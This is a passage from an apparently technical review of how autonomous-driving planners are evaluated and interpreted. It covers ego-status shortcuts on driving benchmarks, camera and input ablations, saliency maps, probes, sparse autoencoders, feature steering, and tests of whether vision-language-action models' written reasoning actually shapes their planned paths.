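Later benchmarks made driving on ego status alone much harder. On NAVSIM, which filters out the easiest scenes, a small network given only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100, while the best camera-based planners score about 94. On Bench2Drive, an ego-status planner called AD-MLP completed no routes successfully, according to *ReAL-AD* (2025). Even position error can show that ego-status planners perform worse if the scenes are hard enough. In *DriveE2E* (2025), AD-MLP had an average error of 8.36 metres, compared with about one metre for camera-based planners.

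However, planners can still score well without information about current traffic. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, took a planner called DrivoR and replaced its camera input with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres. These features describe the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not the cars now present or the current colour of the traffic light. They retrained the planner briefly on this input and tested it on NAVSIM:

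| Input to DrivoR, besides ego status | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9 |
| Features from earlier drives | 91.1 |
| Current camera images | 93.7 |

The planner with stored features drove more cautiously and lost most of its points on progress. It sometimes stopped at red lights. Löwens and colleagues found that in most of those scenes the car was already braking when the test began, so the stored features only had to supply a place to stop. NAVSIM's second edition has 450 recorded scenes and adds 5,462 views from shifted positions (Cao and colleagues), and the planner with stored features again scored close to the original. It lost much more on Bench2Drive, where routes are longer, traffic situations are more demanding and the starting speed reveals little about what the car should do.

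Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner, so their result is about the benchmark. The original DrivoR may respond well to current traffic, but a high NAVSIM score isn't enough to show that it does.

### A driving model with no cameras

Language-model planners may have another shortcut, because they often receive speed and past positions as text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such planners use their cameras and their own reasoning. It used a dataset of about 50,000 samples built from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. Each sample had images from eight cameras, a text prompt and the human driver's path for the next three seconds. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for each path, given the path and accurate data about the scene.

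The researchers then trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, with different parts missing. They tested each on 200 scenes from each of 14 scenario types, both against the recorded path and in a simulator where other road users repeat their recorded movements. The results at three seconds were:

| Version | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
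| Full model | 92.4 | 92.6 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| No cameras or reasoning | 92.5 | 92.9 | 2.45% |
| No history | 87.9 | 82.8 | 5.09% |
| No history or ego status | 81.3 | 57.7 | 5.27% |
| No history, ego status or navigation | 79.2 | 54.6 | 6.58% |

The model without cameras matched the full model, but removing the text inputs lowered the score by 13 points in closed loop. The pattern was similar for a second language model, LLaVA-1.6, and for OmniDrive, a planner whose developers had tried to reduce its dependence on ego status. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate paths and properly formatted reasoning didn't help either, and left the full model at 91.7.

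These versions were trained separately, so their scores don't show which inputs the full model used. To test that, Song and colleagues replaced the full model's images with contradictory ones from another scene. The closed-loop score fell by only 0.1, to 92.3. They also replaced the driving decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from a different scene, then let the model continue to the trajectory. The score was 92.2.

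Both replacement tests have a weakness, because Song and colleagues reported how the scores changed, not how far the plans moved. At three seconds, the open-loop score counts a plan as a miss only if some point is more than 6 metres from the recorded path, so a plan could shift by several metres without penalty. The closed-loop score would reflect a shift that took the car off the road or into another vehicle, but not one within a wide lane. The reasoning test also replaced only the final decision, so the rest of the trace, which described the lanes, lights and nearby vehicles, could still have affected the plan.

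### Attention and false velocities

Song and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on earlier ones, in the version with additional reinforcement learning. In its final layer, 1.8 per cent of the attention from the trajectory tokens went to the images, 27 per cent to the text about speed, history and route, 19 per cent to the reasoning, and the rest to other text. When the model was writing its reasoning, 11.5 per cent went to the images.

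These shares are weak evidence by themselves. Information from the images can reach the plan through the reasoning tokens, without the plan attending to the images directly. A large share doesn't prove influence either. The reasoning received nearly a fifth of the attention, yet in the full model an incompatible decision barely changed the score.

The sideways-velocity probe is more convincing. The researchers added a false sideways component to the reported velocity, equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed, and left the images alone. They measured how far the end of the plan moved, and divided this by the distance the false velocity would have carried the car:

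relative deviation = shift in the plan's endpoint / (δ × speed × 3 seconds)

A value of 0 means the plan was unaffected by the false velocity, and a value of 1 means it drifted as far as the false velocity implied.

| δ | Average shift of endpoint | Relative deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 0.10 | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 0.30 | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

At δ = 0.10, the plan ended nearly 6 metres from where it should have, more than the width of a lane. The input is somewhat unnatural, because cars rarely slide sideways. In the training data, a sideways velocity may have been a sign that the car was beginning to turn, which would explain why the plan exaggerated it. But the images still showed the edges of the road, and a planner that used them properly would not have left the lane.

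Retraining the model with a reward for mentioning the important objects in the scene hardly changed this. The new version mentioned most of them, but δ = 0.10 still moved its plans by 5.77 metres. The plans of GPT-4o, a much larger model not trained for driving, moved by 2.55 metres.

In a related test, the researchers mirrored the car's past path from left to right. The planned manoeuvre switched to the wrong direction, but in every sample they checked by hand, the model's reasoning still argued correctly for the original direction. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* found a similar problem more widely in vision-language models, which often gave plausible answers about driving when images were degraded or missing.

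### Why the blind model scored so well

The model without cameras had indirect access to the scene. Its prompt included the centre of the next stretch of road, the speed limit, and three seconds of driving history from a human who could see the road. If the driver had begun to slow for a pedestrian, the speeds in the prompt reflected that.

In one of the dataset's samples, a car is moving at 3.7 metres per second through a gentle left-hand bend, slightly above the speed limit of 3.2. If we assume that it continues straight, its predicted position three seconds later is about 2.5 metres from where the human driver actually was. If we assume that it keeps turning at the same rate and slows to the limit, the error falls to about 0.6 metres, even though we use no image.

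When a car drives itself, its driving history comes from the planner's own decisions. If the planner has missed a pedestrian, the car's past speeds won't show any reaction to the pedestrian. This is the same problem as the dashboard light, and it has little time to affect the result of a three-second test that starts from human driving.

Non-reactive simulation helps the blind model in another way. The recorded traffic left room for the human driver, so a plan close to the human's path will usually avoid collisions even if the planner has no information about other vehicles. (The simulation can also be too harsh on a planner that strays from that path.)

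The effect of easy scenes is less clear. Song and colleagues labelled half of the 14 scenario types as hard, including changing lanes and starting a turn. On these the blind model scored 88.8 and the full model 88.6, so simple scenes can't account for the whole result. But the labels describe the manoeuvre, and a hard manoeuvre may still be predictable over the next three seconds. A car waiting for a pedestrian to cross usually only has to keep waiting, and in those scenes the blind model scored 95.1 and the full model 95.3.

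An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose one scene in 200 contains a hazard visible only in the camera images, and the blind model scores zero on those scenes. It would lose about half a point overall, which is less than the spread between TransFuser's three training runs on NAVSIM.

The low score without ego status doesn't prove that the model made little use of its cameras. The images all came from a single moment, so they could show a car ahead but not how fast the planner's own car was moving. Any planner would do poorly without that information. The study also lacks a version with neither camera nor text inputs, which would be needed to measure how much the images contributed to the 79.2.

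The evidence is therefore strong that this benchmark can't distinguish a planner with cameras from one without, and that the trained models follow false motion data even when the images contradict it. The evidence that they would miss a child running into the road is much weaker. To test that, engineers could run the models on each scene with and without the child, starting before the driver reacts, and check that the two plans differ.

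### When a planner should depend on its own speed

A planner that ignored its speed would be dangerous, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose a red light is 30 metres ahead. At 10 metres per second, the car can stop in time by braking at 1.7 metres per second squared, but at 15 it needs 3.75. An inspector can raise the reported speed, adjust the history to match and check whether the planner brakes harder, as it should if it uses speed properly. A planner that just continues its present motion will plan to cross the stop line.

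Baidu's planner passed a rough version of this test. When Li and colleagues at Baidu fixed its reported speed at 10 metres per second, the car accelerated noticeably but still steered to avoid obstacles.

Training can determine whether ego status helps or harms. *DriveMLP* (2026) compared planners on nuPlan with and without it:

| Planner and training | Without ego status | With ego status |
|---|---|---|
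| Small network, imitation | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Transformer, imitation | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Small network, closed-loop reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 90.4 |

Adding ego status as an input lowered the same small network's score by about a point under imitation learning but raised it by more than 11 points under reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that in closed-loop training the history comes from the network's own driving, so copying it earns no reward when the situation requires a different action.

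The planner's design also affects which inputs the plan depends on. *PixelPilot* (2026) describes a VLA that first plans in the image and then converts the plan to positions on the road. Its error was 0.71 metres with images alone and 0.90 metres with ego status alone, while OmniDrive and another VLA, Impromptu-VLA, did much better with ego status alone. PixelPilot can evidently plan from images, but an inspector would still have to give it conflicting images and ego status to find out which its plans follow.

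## Reading and altering the network's internal features

An inspector who changes a planner's inputs can test only the causes they have thought of. With access to the weights, they can also record the network's activations between the input image and the output path, look for the features represented there, and alter those features. The methods differ greatly in how much they prove.

### Heat maps

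A heat map colours each pixel by how much it affected a chosen output, such as the planned speed after three seconds. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Other methods start from the output and divide it among the neurons that produced it, layer by layer. Motzkus and Bernhard used one of these, layer-wise relevance propagation, on two planners:

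relevance of neuron i = (zᵢ·wᵢ / Σ zⱼ·wⱼ) × relevance of the neuron it feeds

Here z is a neuron's activation and w is the weight of its connection. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.8, they receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. The software repeats this for each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

A bright patch on the lorry shows an engineer where to look, but it would be in the same place whether the network was using the lorry's brake lights, its distance or its colour. Motzkus and Bernhard list further problems. Some internal features respond to lighting or weather, which have no particular place in the image, and others respond to everything except a certain object. In GTRS, a planner based on Hydra-MDP, the structure of the image network itself produces high values in the middle of the image, which can hide the pattern the engineer is looking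 for.

A map can also look convincing without depending on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained parameters of image classifiers with random numbers and redrew the maps. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same maps. An inspector can run this check on a planner and discard any method whose maps barely change.

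### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a fact about the scene from the activations x. It is usually linear:

prediction = w·x + b

Engineers label some scenes, fit the probe's w and b to them, and test the probe on other scenes. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on three driving world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop as well as plan a path. They fitted their probes on 232 images and tested them on 66. The probes averaged about 73 per cent at telling whether a traffic light was red or green and whether a car was moving or stationary, where guessing would score 50. The probes used a compressed copy of the activations, so the originals may contain more information.

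A successful probe, like a correct bounding box, shows only that the network contains the information, not that the planner uses it. Suppose neuron A is active at red lights, neuron B is active when the car ahead brakes, and the next layer calculates braking as 0·A + 2·B. A probe can identify red lights perfectly from A, but setting A to zero doesn't change the plan.

Probes can also pick up the wrong cue. If the car ahead brakes at every red light in the labelled scenes, a probe for red lights may rely on the braking instead. Testing it on scenes with only one of the two cues would expose this. Frames from the same drive cause a similar problem, because a probe can learn to recognise the drive. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore kept entire drives out of the fitting data, and marked down a set of features if a probe could identify a scene's drive from them.

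### Deciding through named concepts

Engineers can ensure that a probe's output matters by making the planner decide through it. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, did this with a planner from the company Motional. The planner scores 146 candidate paths and picks the best. Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), removes the final layer R and puts a concept classifier C and a new final layer R′ in its place:

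original score = R(z)

new score = R′(C(z))

Here z denotes the planner's activations for one candidate path. The classifier has eight or ten outputs, each trained to match a label such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". R′ learns to choose the same paths as the original planner while the rest of the network stays frozen. In simulation, the driving results changed by less than 1 per cent.

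The study appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. Tomov (2026) announced it for Motional the same day in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, and MIT publicised it in the MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

Kenny and colleagues call these explanations causally faithful because the score depends only on the concept outputs. That is true, but it is less certain that the concept names fully describe what the outputs encode. For example, two paths that creep straight ahead behind the same parked car would have nearly the same labels, so R′ has to rank them using small differences in the outputs, which may carry information unrelated to the named concepts.

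The accuracy figures also suggest that the classifier's outputs carry a good deal of driving information beyond their labels. Researchers call this information leakage. On held-out data, the classifier's mean accuracy was 54 per cent and its mean precision 23 per cent, so roughly three in four positive readings were wrong, although MIT News describes the concept identification as accurate in a wide range of settings. The planner still drove as well as before. De Santis, who works on similar models, told MIT News that such a model "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of".

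### CW-Net in a real car

On a private track, safety drivers rode in a car with the concept readings on a screen. Three surprises came up during the tests.

In one case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle". When the driver manually moved the car away from some parked cars, the probability fell and the car set off again. This is the weakest of the three cases. The researchers detected this concept with a classifier that ran beside the original final layer and had no part in choosing the path, so it was an auxiliary output like any other. Moving the car also changed other things besides its distance from the parked cars.

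In another case, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, so the cone did not cause the stop. Both times, the reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked at almost the same level just before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle. To confirm that the concept caused the stop, engineers could hold its output low and check whether the car drove on.

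The last case involved a cyclist. The car stopped every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed and began to engage self-driving from lower speeds. Engineers later found that the planner was not set up to receive data on cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit the rider. A separate emergency system had stopped the car. An observer who inferred an objective from these stops would have wrongly concluded that the planner was avoiding cyclists.

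The engineers could confirm this because Motional's planner receives a list of objects, which an end-to-end model does not. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

The researchers then showed replays of the three cases to nine Motional employees and 30 members of the public. After seeing the concept readings, 8 of the 9 and 27 of the 30 moved towards the correct explanation of what the car had done. Another 100 people watched scenes from Las Vegas in which a person drove and CW-Net ran in the background. For surprising events, those who saw the concepts did better than a control group at naming the planner's inputs (by 1.29 standard deviations), explaining its behaviour (1.00) and predicting what it would do (0.61). For unsurprising events, the groups did not differ significantly.

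These results are useful for drivers who have to supervise a car, but less useful for finding an unknown objective, because engineers chose the eight or ten concepts in advance.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds its own list of features. Engineers record a planner's activations x over many scenes and train a small network to rewrite each x as a few active features z, then rebuild x from them:

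z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc·x))

x̂ = W_dec·z

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. If a scene has z₇ = 2 and z₃₁ = 0.5, the rebuilt activations are twice direction 7 plus half of direction 31. Training uses no labels. The hope is that, if only a few features can be active at once, the best way to rebuild the activations is to give each recurring element of driving its own direction.

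Training often leaves some features that are never active. Engineers add a second term to the loss to revive them, for example one that trains the inactive features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed.

Gagvani and colleagues trained an SAE on each of the four layers of their single-camera planner and mainly studied the last. By that layer, the planner has condensed the scene into 384 numbers, which it uses to generate and score its 50 paths. The SAE has 384 features, with at most 24 active in a scene. Motzkus and Bernhard trained theirs just before the scorer in GTRS and iPad, and settled on 256 features with 64 active.

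SAEs are meant to undo superposition, but a dictionary with 384 entries for 384 neurons cannot list more features than neurons, so some of its entries may still be mixtures. Motzkus and Bernhard kept the dictionary small because they found that larger ones spread speed and acceleration over several features and were more likely to memorise particular drives, since NAVSIM has many scenes from the same drives.

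### Naming a feature

An inspector usually starts working out what a feature stands for by looking at the scenes where it is most active. In GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard found several features for a car ahead, which differed in sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Two of them responded to the same car at two different moments. Another feature responded to yellow road markings at left turns. It was highly active in a scene where the car could have turned left, but it lowered the score of the path that went straight on. A feature's activity and its effect on the chosen path are therefore separate measurements.

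Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes. The four resulting groups, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features, corresponded to slow driving straight ahead, left turns, fast driving straight ahead and right turns. The researchers could recover the route intent (straight, left or right) from the most active group in 98.3 per cent of scenes.

This figure is a useful check that the SAE preserves a known signal, but the SAE did not discover a hidden one, because route intent is one of the planner's inputs and enters the network a few layers earlier. Most scenes were also easy. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight, 92.9 for left and 86.4 for right, which can average 98.3 only if roughly 78 to 89 per cent of the scenes were straight. Always answering "straight" would have been right that often.

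To find out how much the features depend on the camera, the researchers took 9,000 images and ran each with all three route intents and two driving histories, one stationary and one at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent alone | 26.1% |
| Driving history alone | 24.0% |
| Intent and history in combination | 16.9% |
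| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with intent, history or both | 18.5% |

Two-thirds of the variation in the features was unrelated to the image. The inputs' shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each one, and some combinations were unnatural, such as an intent to turn right where there is no right turn. The shares also measure only how much the features vary, and a small variation may greatly affect the plan. Even so, an inspector who names this planner's features from images alone will often be looking at the wrong input.

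### Steering a feature

A name becomes more credible if altering the feature changes the plan in the expected way. To steer a feature, engineers add to its activation, rebuild x and run the rest of the planner:

new zᵢ = max(0, zᵢ + α·sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a typical amount of variation for that feature and α sets the strength of the change. Gagvani and colleagues tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 on each of the 340 features that were ever active in their validation scenes, using the 64 scenes where each feature was most active.

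Altering some features had specific, consistent effects. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. Feature 326 moved the end of the path sideways in 95 per cent of its scenes. Feature 228 mainly widened the gap between the best and second-best scores.

The researchers then checked whether the features that respond to a hazard also cause braking. They used an image-editing model to change 193 green lights to red and add 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs, while keeping the planner's other inputs the same. If a feature rises when the light turns red and helps make the car stop, raising it by hand should also make the car brake. The direction of a feature's response to the edit matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61 per cent of cases, where chance would give about 50. The correlation between the two was 0.17, so one accounts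 for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

The link may be this weak for several reasons. The researchers measured steering in the scenes where a feature was already most active, which did not necessarily contain traffic lights. Several features may jointly produce the same behaviour, so that raising one has little effect. Some edits were also poor. One added a stop sign but also warped the street and deleted parked cars. Whatever the reason, a feature identified by its response to images of red lights often won't make the network brake for them.

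Natural correlations were also an unreliable guide to the effect of steering a feature. A feature's correlation with braking had the same direction as the effect of steering it for 57 per cent of features. For the curvature of the path, the directions agreed for only 40 per cent, so an inspector who relied on correlations would have got the direction wrong for most features.

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to correct the scorer, which reduced the error of the chosen paths by 3.4 per cent. A correction based on the raw activations reduced it by 2.7 per cent. The original error was 1.40 metres, so using the features instead of the raw activations removed about one more centimetre of error.

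### Tracing a feature to an output

GTRS, like Hydra-MDP, has a separate head for each part of its score, so an inspector can ask which features affect the collision head and which affect the traffic-light head. Researchers call the resulting map a circuit. Motzkus and Bernhard built theirs in two steps. First they estimated every feature's effect on every head:

estimated effect = (change in the head's output per unit of the feature) × (feature's activation − its average)

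If a head's output rises by 0.02 for each unit of a feature, and that feature is at 5 in this scene but averages 1, its estimated effect is (5 − 1) × 0.02 = 0.08. This estimate is quick to compute but assumes that the output changes linearly with the feature. A second test, run on the most promising features, set each one to its average, reran the head and measured how far the output moved. For each head, the map keeps only the connections that are strong compared with that head's strongest one.

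The researchers traced the features for a car ahead and found that they influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights, not just the collision heads. They attribute this to the network having learned that a car close in front often means a junction or a queue at a light.

This is the lorry shortcut from the red-light example, found inside a trained planner. It does not prove that GTRS ignores the lights, because the second step measures the size of an effect but not its direction, and the traffic-light head may respond to both the car and the light. The benchmark would hardly reveal the difference, since GTRS already scored 0.999 on traffic lights. To find out, engineers would have to remove the car from scenes with a red light and check whether the head still penalises a path that crosses the line.

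The same features also had a much stronger influence on the collision heads when the planner scored paths likely to hit the car in front than when it scored the chosen path. We would hope to see this in a scorer that relates a car to the consequences of a manoeuvre.

iPad appears to ignore its rear camera. Removing the camera did not change the network's features, and researchers could measure no gradient from the prediction back to it. The training objective may be the reason, since the PDM score doesn't penalise being hit from behind. On a real road, a planner needs the rear view before it changes lanes.

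### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also used their circuit to change how GTRS drives. One feature, number 177, lowered the outputs of several heads, and two others, 59 and 71, were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene:

| Measure | SAE inserted, nothing removed | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Extended PDM score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
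| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

A gain of nearly 0.1 without retraining is striking, but the comparison flatters it. Inserting an SAE already changes the planner, because the rebuilt activations are never exact. The untouched GTRS scored 0.524, so the real gain is 0.069. The choice of SAE also matters a great deal:

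| Version of GTRS | Activation variance preserved | Extended score |
|---|---|---|
| No SAE | all | 0.524 |
| 64 features, 16 active | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 features, 32 active | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 features, 64 active | 99.5% | 0.496 |
| 1,024 features, 64 active | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 features, 128 active | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The last of these beat the unmodified planner by 0.028, even though no features had been removed. Small reconstruction errors can evidently move the score in either direction, so some of the gain from removing the three features may have little to do with what those features represent.

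Motzkus and Bernhard report scores on the NAVSIM evaluation set but don't state which scenes they used to choose the features. If those scenes overlap with the evaluation set, the gain is probably somewhat inflated. They selected the features for their influence on the heads rather than by trying combinations until the score rose, which limits the problem. A fairer test would choose the features on half of the drives, score the planner on the other half, and compare the result with that of removing three other equally active features.

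The gains and losses also have a simple explanation. The altered planner drove less far, so it left the road and hit things less often. In the extended score, losing 0.1 of progress lowers the score by at most 0.031, while leaving the road brings it to zero. Any change that made GTRS more cautious might have raised the score in the same way. Engineers could check this by giving the progress head less weight until progress fell to 0.538. If the score rose as much, altering features 177, 59 and 71 would be one way of making the planner cautious, and the researchers would not necessarily have found and repaired a fault.

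### Larger models

In November 2026, Tao and colleagues extended these methods to bigger networks. They compared seven kinds of dictionary on three layers of each of their three world models. In some dictionaries, a feature is a block of up to four directions instead of one, because an object such as a car varies in several ways at once. Their own version also lets a block contribute to neighbouring parts of the image, which suits roads and other large structures.

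The best dictionary preserved 75 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 68 per cent for an ordinary SAE. Both lost far more than the SAEs on GTRS did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single feature that best located roads had an overlap of 0.67 with the road labels. The average across the best features for roads, cars, large vehicles and traffic lights was 0.35, so the last three can only have averaged about 0.24. Better reconstruction didn't guarantee more meaningful features, because one kind of dictionary rebuilt the activations less accurately than the ordinary SAE but matched the labels better.

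The researchers also prevented two simulated collisions by editing the planner's activations. In one scene, strengthening a direction associated with the backs of cars made the planner slow down behind a box truck. In the other, removing a feature associated with roads made it slow down and steer clear of a delivery truck. Both edits worked with three different sets of random numbers. However, the researchers found them by searching on those same two scenes, and the edits were 10.3 and 2.5 times the size of the original activations. Changes this large may reveal little about normal driving.

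For VLAs, the nearest evidence comes from robots that handle objects. Swann and colleagues (2026), cited by Gagvani and colleagues, trained SAEs on VLAs that control such robots and found that altering individual features could steer the robot's movements. A driving VLA has a similar structure, but its mistakes have different causes and its features may not be as easy to find.

The planners in the most detailed studies are far smaller than those on the road. A standard transformer has about 12 × width² × layers parameters, so Gagvani and colleagues' planner, including its image network, probably has around 30 million. Alpamayo 1.5 has over 300 times as many, and Alpamayo 2 Super over 1,000 times as many. The world models are closer in size. The image-processing part of the two larger ones has 30 layers and a width of 3,072, so it should have roughly 3.4 billion parameters.

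Size is only part of the difficulty. Gagvani and colleagues designed their planner so that everything it uses passes through a single set of 384 numbers. Alpamayo has no such bottleneck, so an inspector would have to choose among many layers, positions and moments. Tao and colleagues stored 3.8 terabytes of activations to cover nine layers for about 75,000 scenes. A rare hazard may not occur even in a sample that large, and an SAE will not learn a feature for something missing from its training data.

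### From features to an objective

A list of features describes what a network distinguishes, and steering and circuit analysis show which of these distinctions affect the plan. To have an objective, the network would also need a consistent rule for preferring some outcomes to others, and that rule need not appear as a separate feature.

The rule a planner's scorer follows can't be written down as a fixed weight for each feature, because the weights change with the situation. In GTRS, the car-ahead features had a strong effect on the collision heads for dangerous paths and a weaker one for safe paths, so a table of weights from one scene would be wrong in the next. The outcome, such as avoiding a collision, may stay constant while the features that matter vary.

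Features can still help an inspector decide which of two objectives a planner has. Suppose a planner stops behind a lorry at a red light, and the inspector suppresses the car-ahead features. The planner's score for driving across the line should rise if it follows the car ahead, but stay low if it obeys the light. The inspector can then raise the same features at a green light with nothing in front. Because steering a feature often has unexpected effects, the test also needs controls in which the inspector alters unrelated features by the same amount.

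A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the objective may depend on activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. On GTRS, the half a per cent of the variance that the SAE missed was enough to lower the score by 0.028. Researchers could estimate how often inspectors miss an objective by running the whole procedure on planners with a planted one and counting the misses.

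## Testing whether the model's stated reasons steer the car

A vision-language-action model writes a reason for each manoeuvre, such as "slow down because the lorry ahead is braking", before it outputs the path. An inspector can take this text as the model's reason only if it affects the path, which researchers can test by changing the text and checking whether the path changes. If it does, the inspector may not need to search the model's activations for a reason.

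NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* presents these traces as a working part of the driving system, and lists human-readable explanations and safety checks during driving among their benefits. To measure the gain, the developers fine-tuned two models of half a billion parameters, one on traces and paths and the other on paths alone. On difficult clips, the best of six proposed paths had an error of 0.868 metres with traces and 0.994 without. In 75 simulated scenes, training with traces cut road departures from 17 to 11 per cent and close encounters from 4 to 3 per cent. With margins of error of two to three points, the fall in close encounters could easily be chance.

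These results are evidence that training on text helps, but it could help even if the text doesn't steer the car. Learning to write about construction barriers could improve the layers that detect barriers, and the path would then improve even if the action expert did not use the words. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that chose the action. They had an annotator compare Alpamayo's traces from before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The path often moved closer to the human driver's even where the trace had stayed the same or got worse.

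Reinforcement learning raised the agreement between Alpamayo-R1's text and path from 0.62 to 0.85, but the two can agree without one influencing the other. For example, the same image of a red light can produce both the word "stop" and a path that stops. Training can raise agreement by making the path follow the text, or by making the text better at predicting a path that the images already determine.

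### How the text reaches the path

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, warn that a trace may look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action network produced the path. The planner's design determines how far the text can affect the path at all:

| Planner | What the path-producing part receives |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA | The text itself, because text and path form one sequence of tokens |
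| Alpamayo | Stored activations for the images, past motion and trace |
| ORION | An embedding from the language model, not the written text |
| OmniDrive | Nothing from the trace |

Editing OmniDrive's text cannot change its path, so the text is another auxiliary output. In the other three designs, the text can influence the path but is not guaranteed to.

Writing the trace is also slow. In NVIDIA's timing test, it took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each plan. Some developers have therefore replaced the text with internal activations, which leaves an inspector no trace to test. Tang and colleagues cite one such planner, OneVL, which scored 88.84 on NAVSIM in 4.46 seconds, compared with 88.29 in 6.58 seconds for a version that wrote out its reasoning.

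### Editing the trace

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four planners in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each planner write its trace and produce a path. They then replaced the trace with an edited version and generated a new path, keeping the images, past motion and random seed the same.

A network may react to any change of wording, so they also had a language model paraphrase each trace without changing its meaning. They subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

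effect of an edit = distance between the edited and original paths − distance between the paraphrased and original paths

If a contradiction moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. Finally, blanking the cameras and measuring how far the path moved gave a scale for each planner.

There were five kinds of edit. The researchers deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or inserted a decision from another scene. They also had a language model rewrite the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", or negated it with a template, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the way was clear. As percentages of the camera-blanking effect, the results were:

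| Planner | Deleted | Filler | From another scene | Rewritten | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

The figures for ORION come from a different dataset. AutoVLA's figures cover the same 349 driving events as those for the Alpamayo models, and the pattern was similar on a second dataset.

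Deleting AutoVLA's text changed its path more than altering the text's meaning did. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's trace moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but all three ways of changing the decision had a clear effect. For Alpamayo-R1, only rewriting the decision had a strong effect. Manalu and colleagues describe the version of R1 they tested as trained by imitation alone, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 also had reinforcement learning. Rewarding agreement between text and path may therefore have strengthened the link between them, although this compares only two models.

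The effect of 14 to 19 per cent looks small partly because it is measured against blanking every camera, which is a drastic change. The edits moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.48 to 0.64 metres and its endpoint by 1.6 to 2.1 metres. A more useful comparison would be how far each edit should have moved the path. Changing a small nudge from left to right should move it by a metre or less. Changing a stop into "proceed at the current speed" should move it by about 16 metres on average, if the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and would otherwise have braked at 2.5 metres per second squared. An average of 0.6 metres could therefore mean that the planner followed small edits almost fully or largely ignored big ones.

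The planner should also be able to ignore its trace in some cases. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and somebody edits the trace to read that the way is clear, the car should still stop. But a planner that can do this computes its path at least partly from the images without using the trace, and the trace doesn't describe that computation.

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the traces depend on the images. They used image-editing software to remove the object that each trace gave as the reason for the manoeuvre, including 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, and ran the planners again. None of the new traces cited the removed object as still present, but the path didn't always match the new trace. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original trace described nudging right around a stopped truck. After the edit, the trace described nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path barely changed.

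### Left and right

Manalu and colleagues then compared unedited traces with the paths that accompanied them. In scenes where the trace contained a move to the left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance.

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its text, but contradicting the text hardly changed the path. Agreement between the two can therefore wrongly suggest that the text steers the car. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may determine both the text and the path.

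Alpamayo's result looks damning, but the way the researchers judged direction could explain part of it. They describe no correction for bends in the road. A car that stays in its lane on a bend of radius R ends up to one side of its original heading by roughly:

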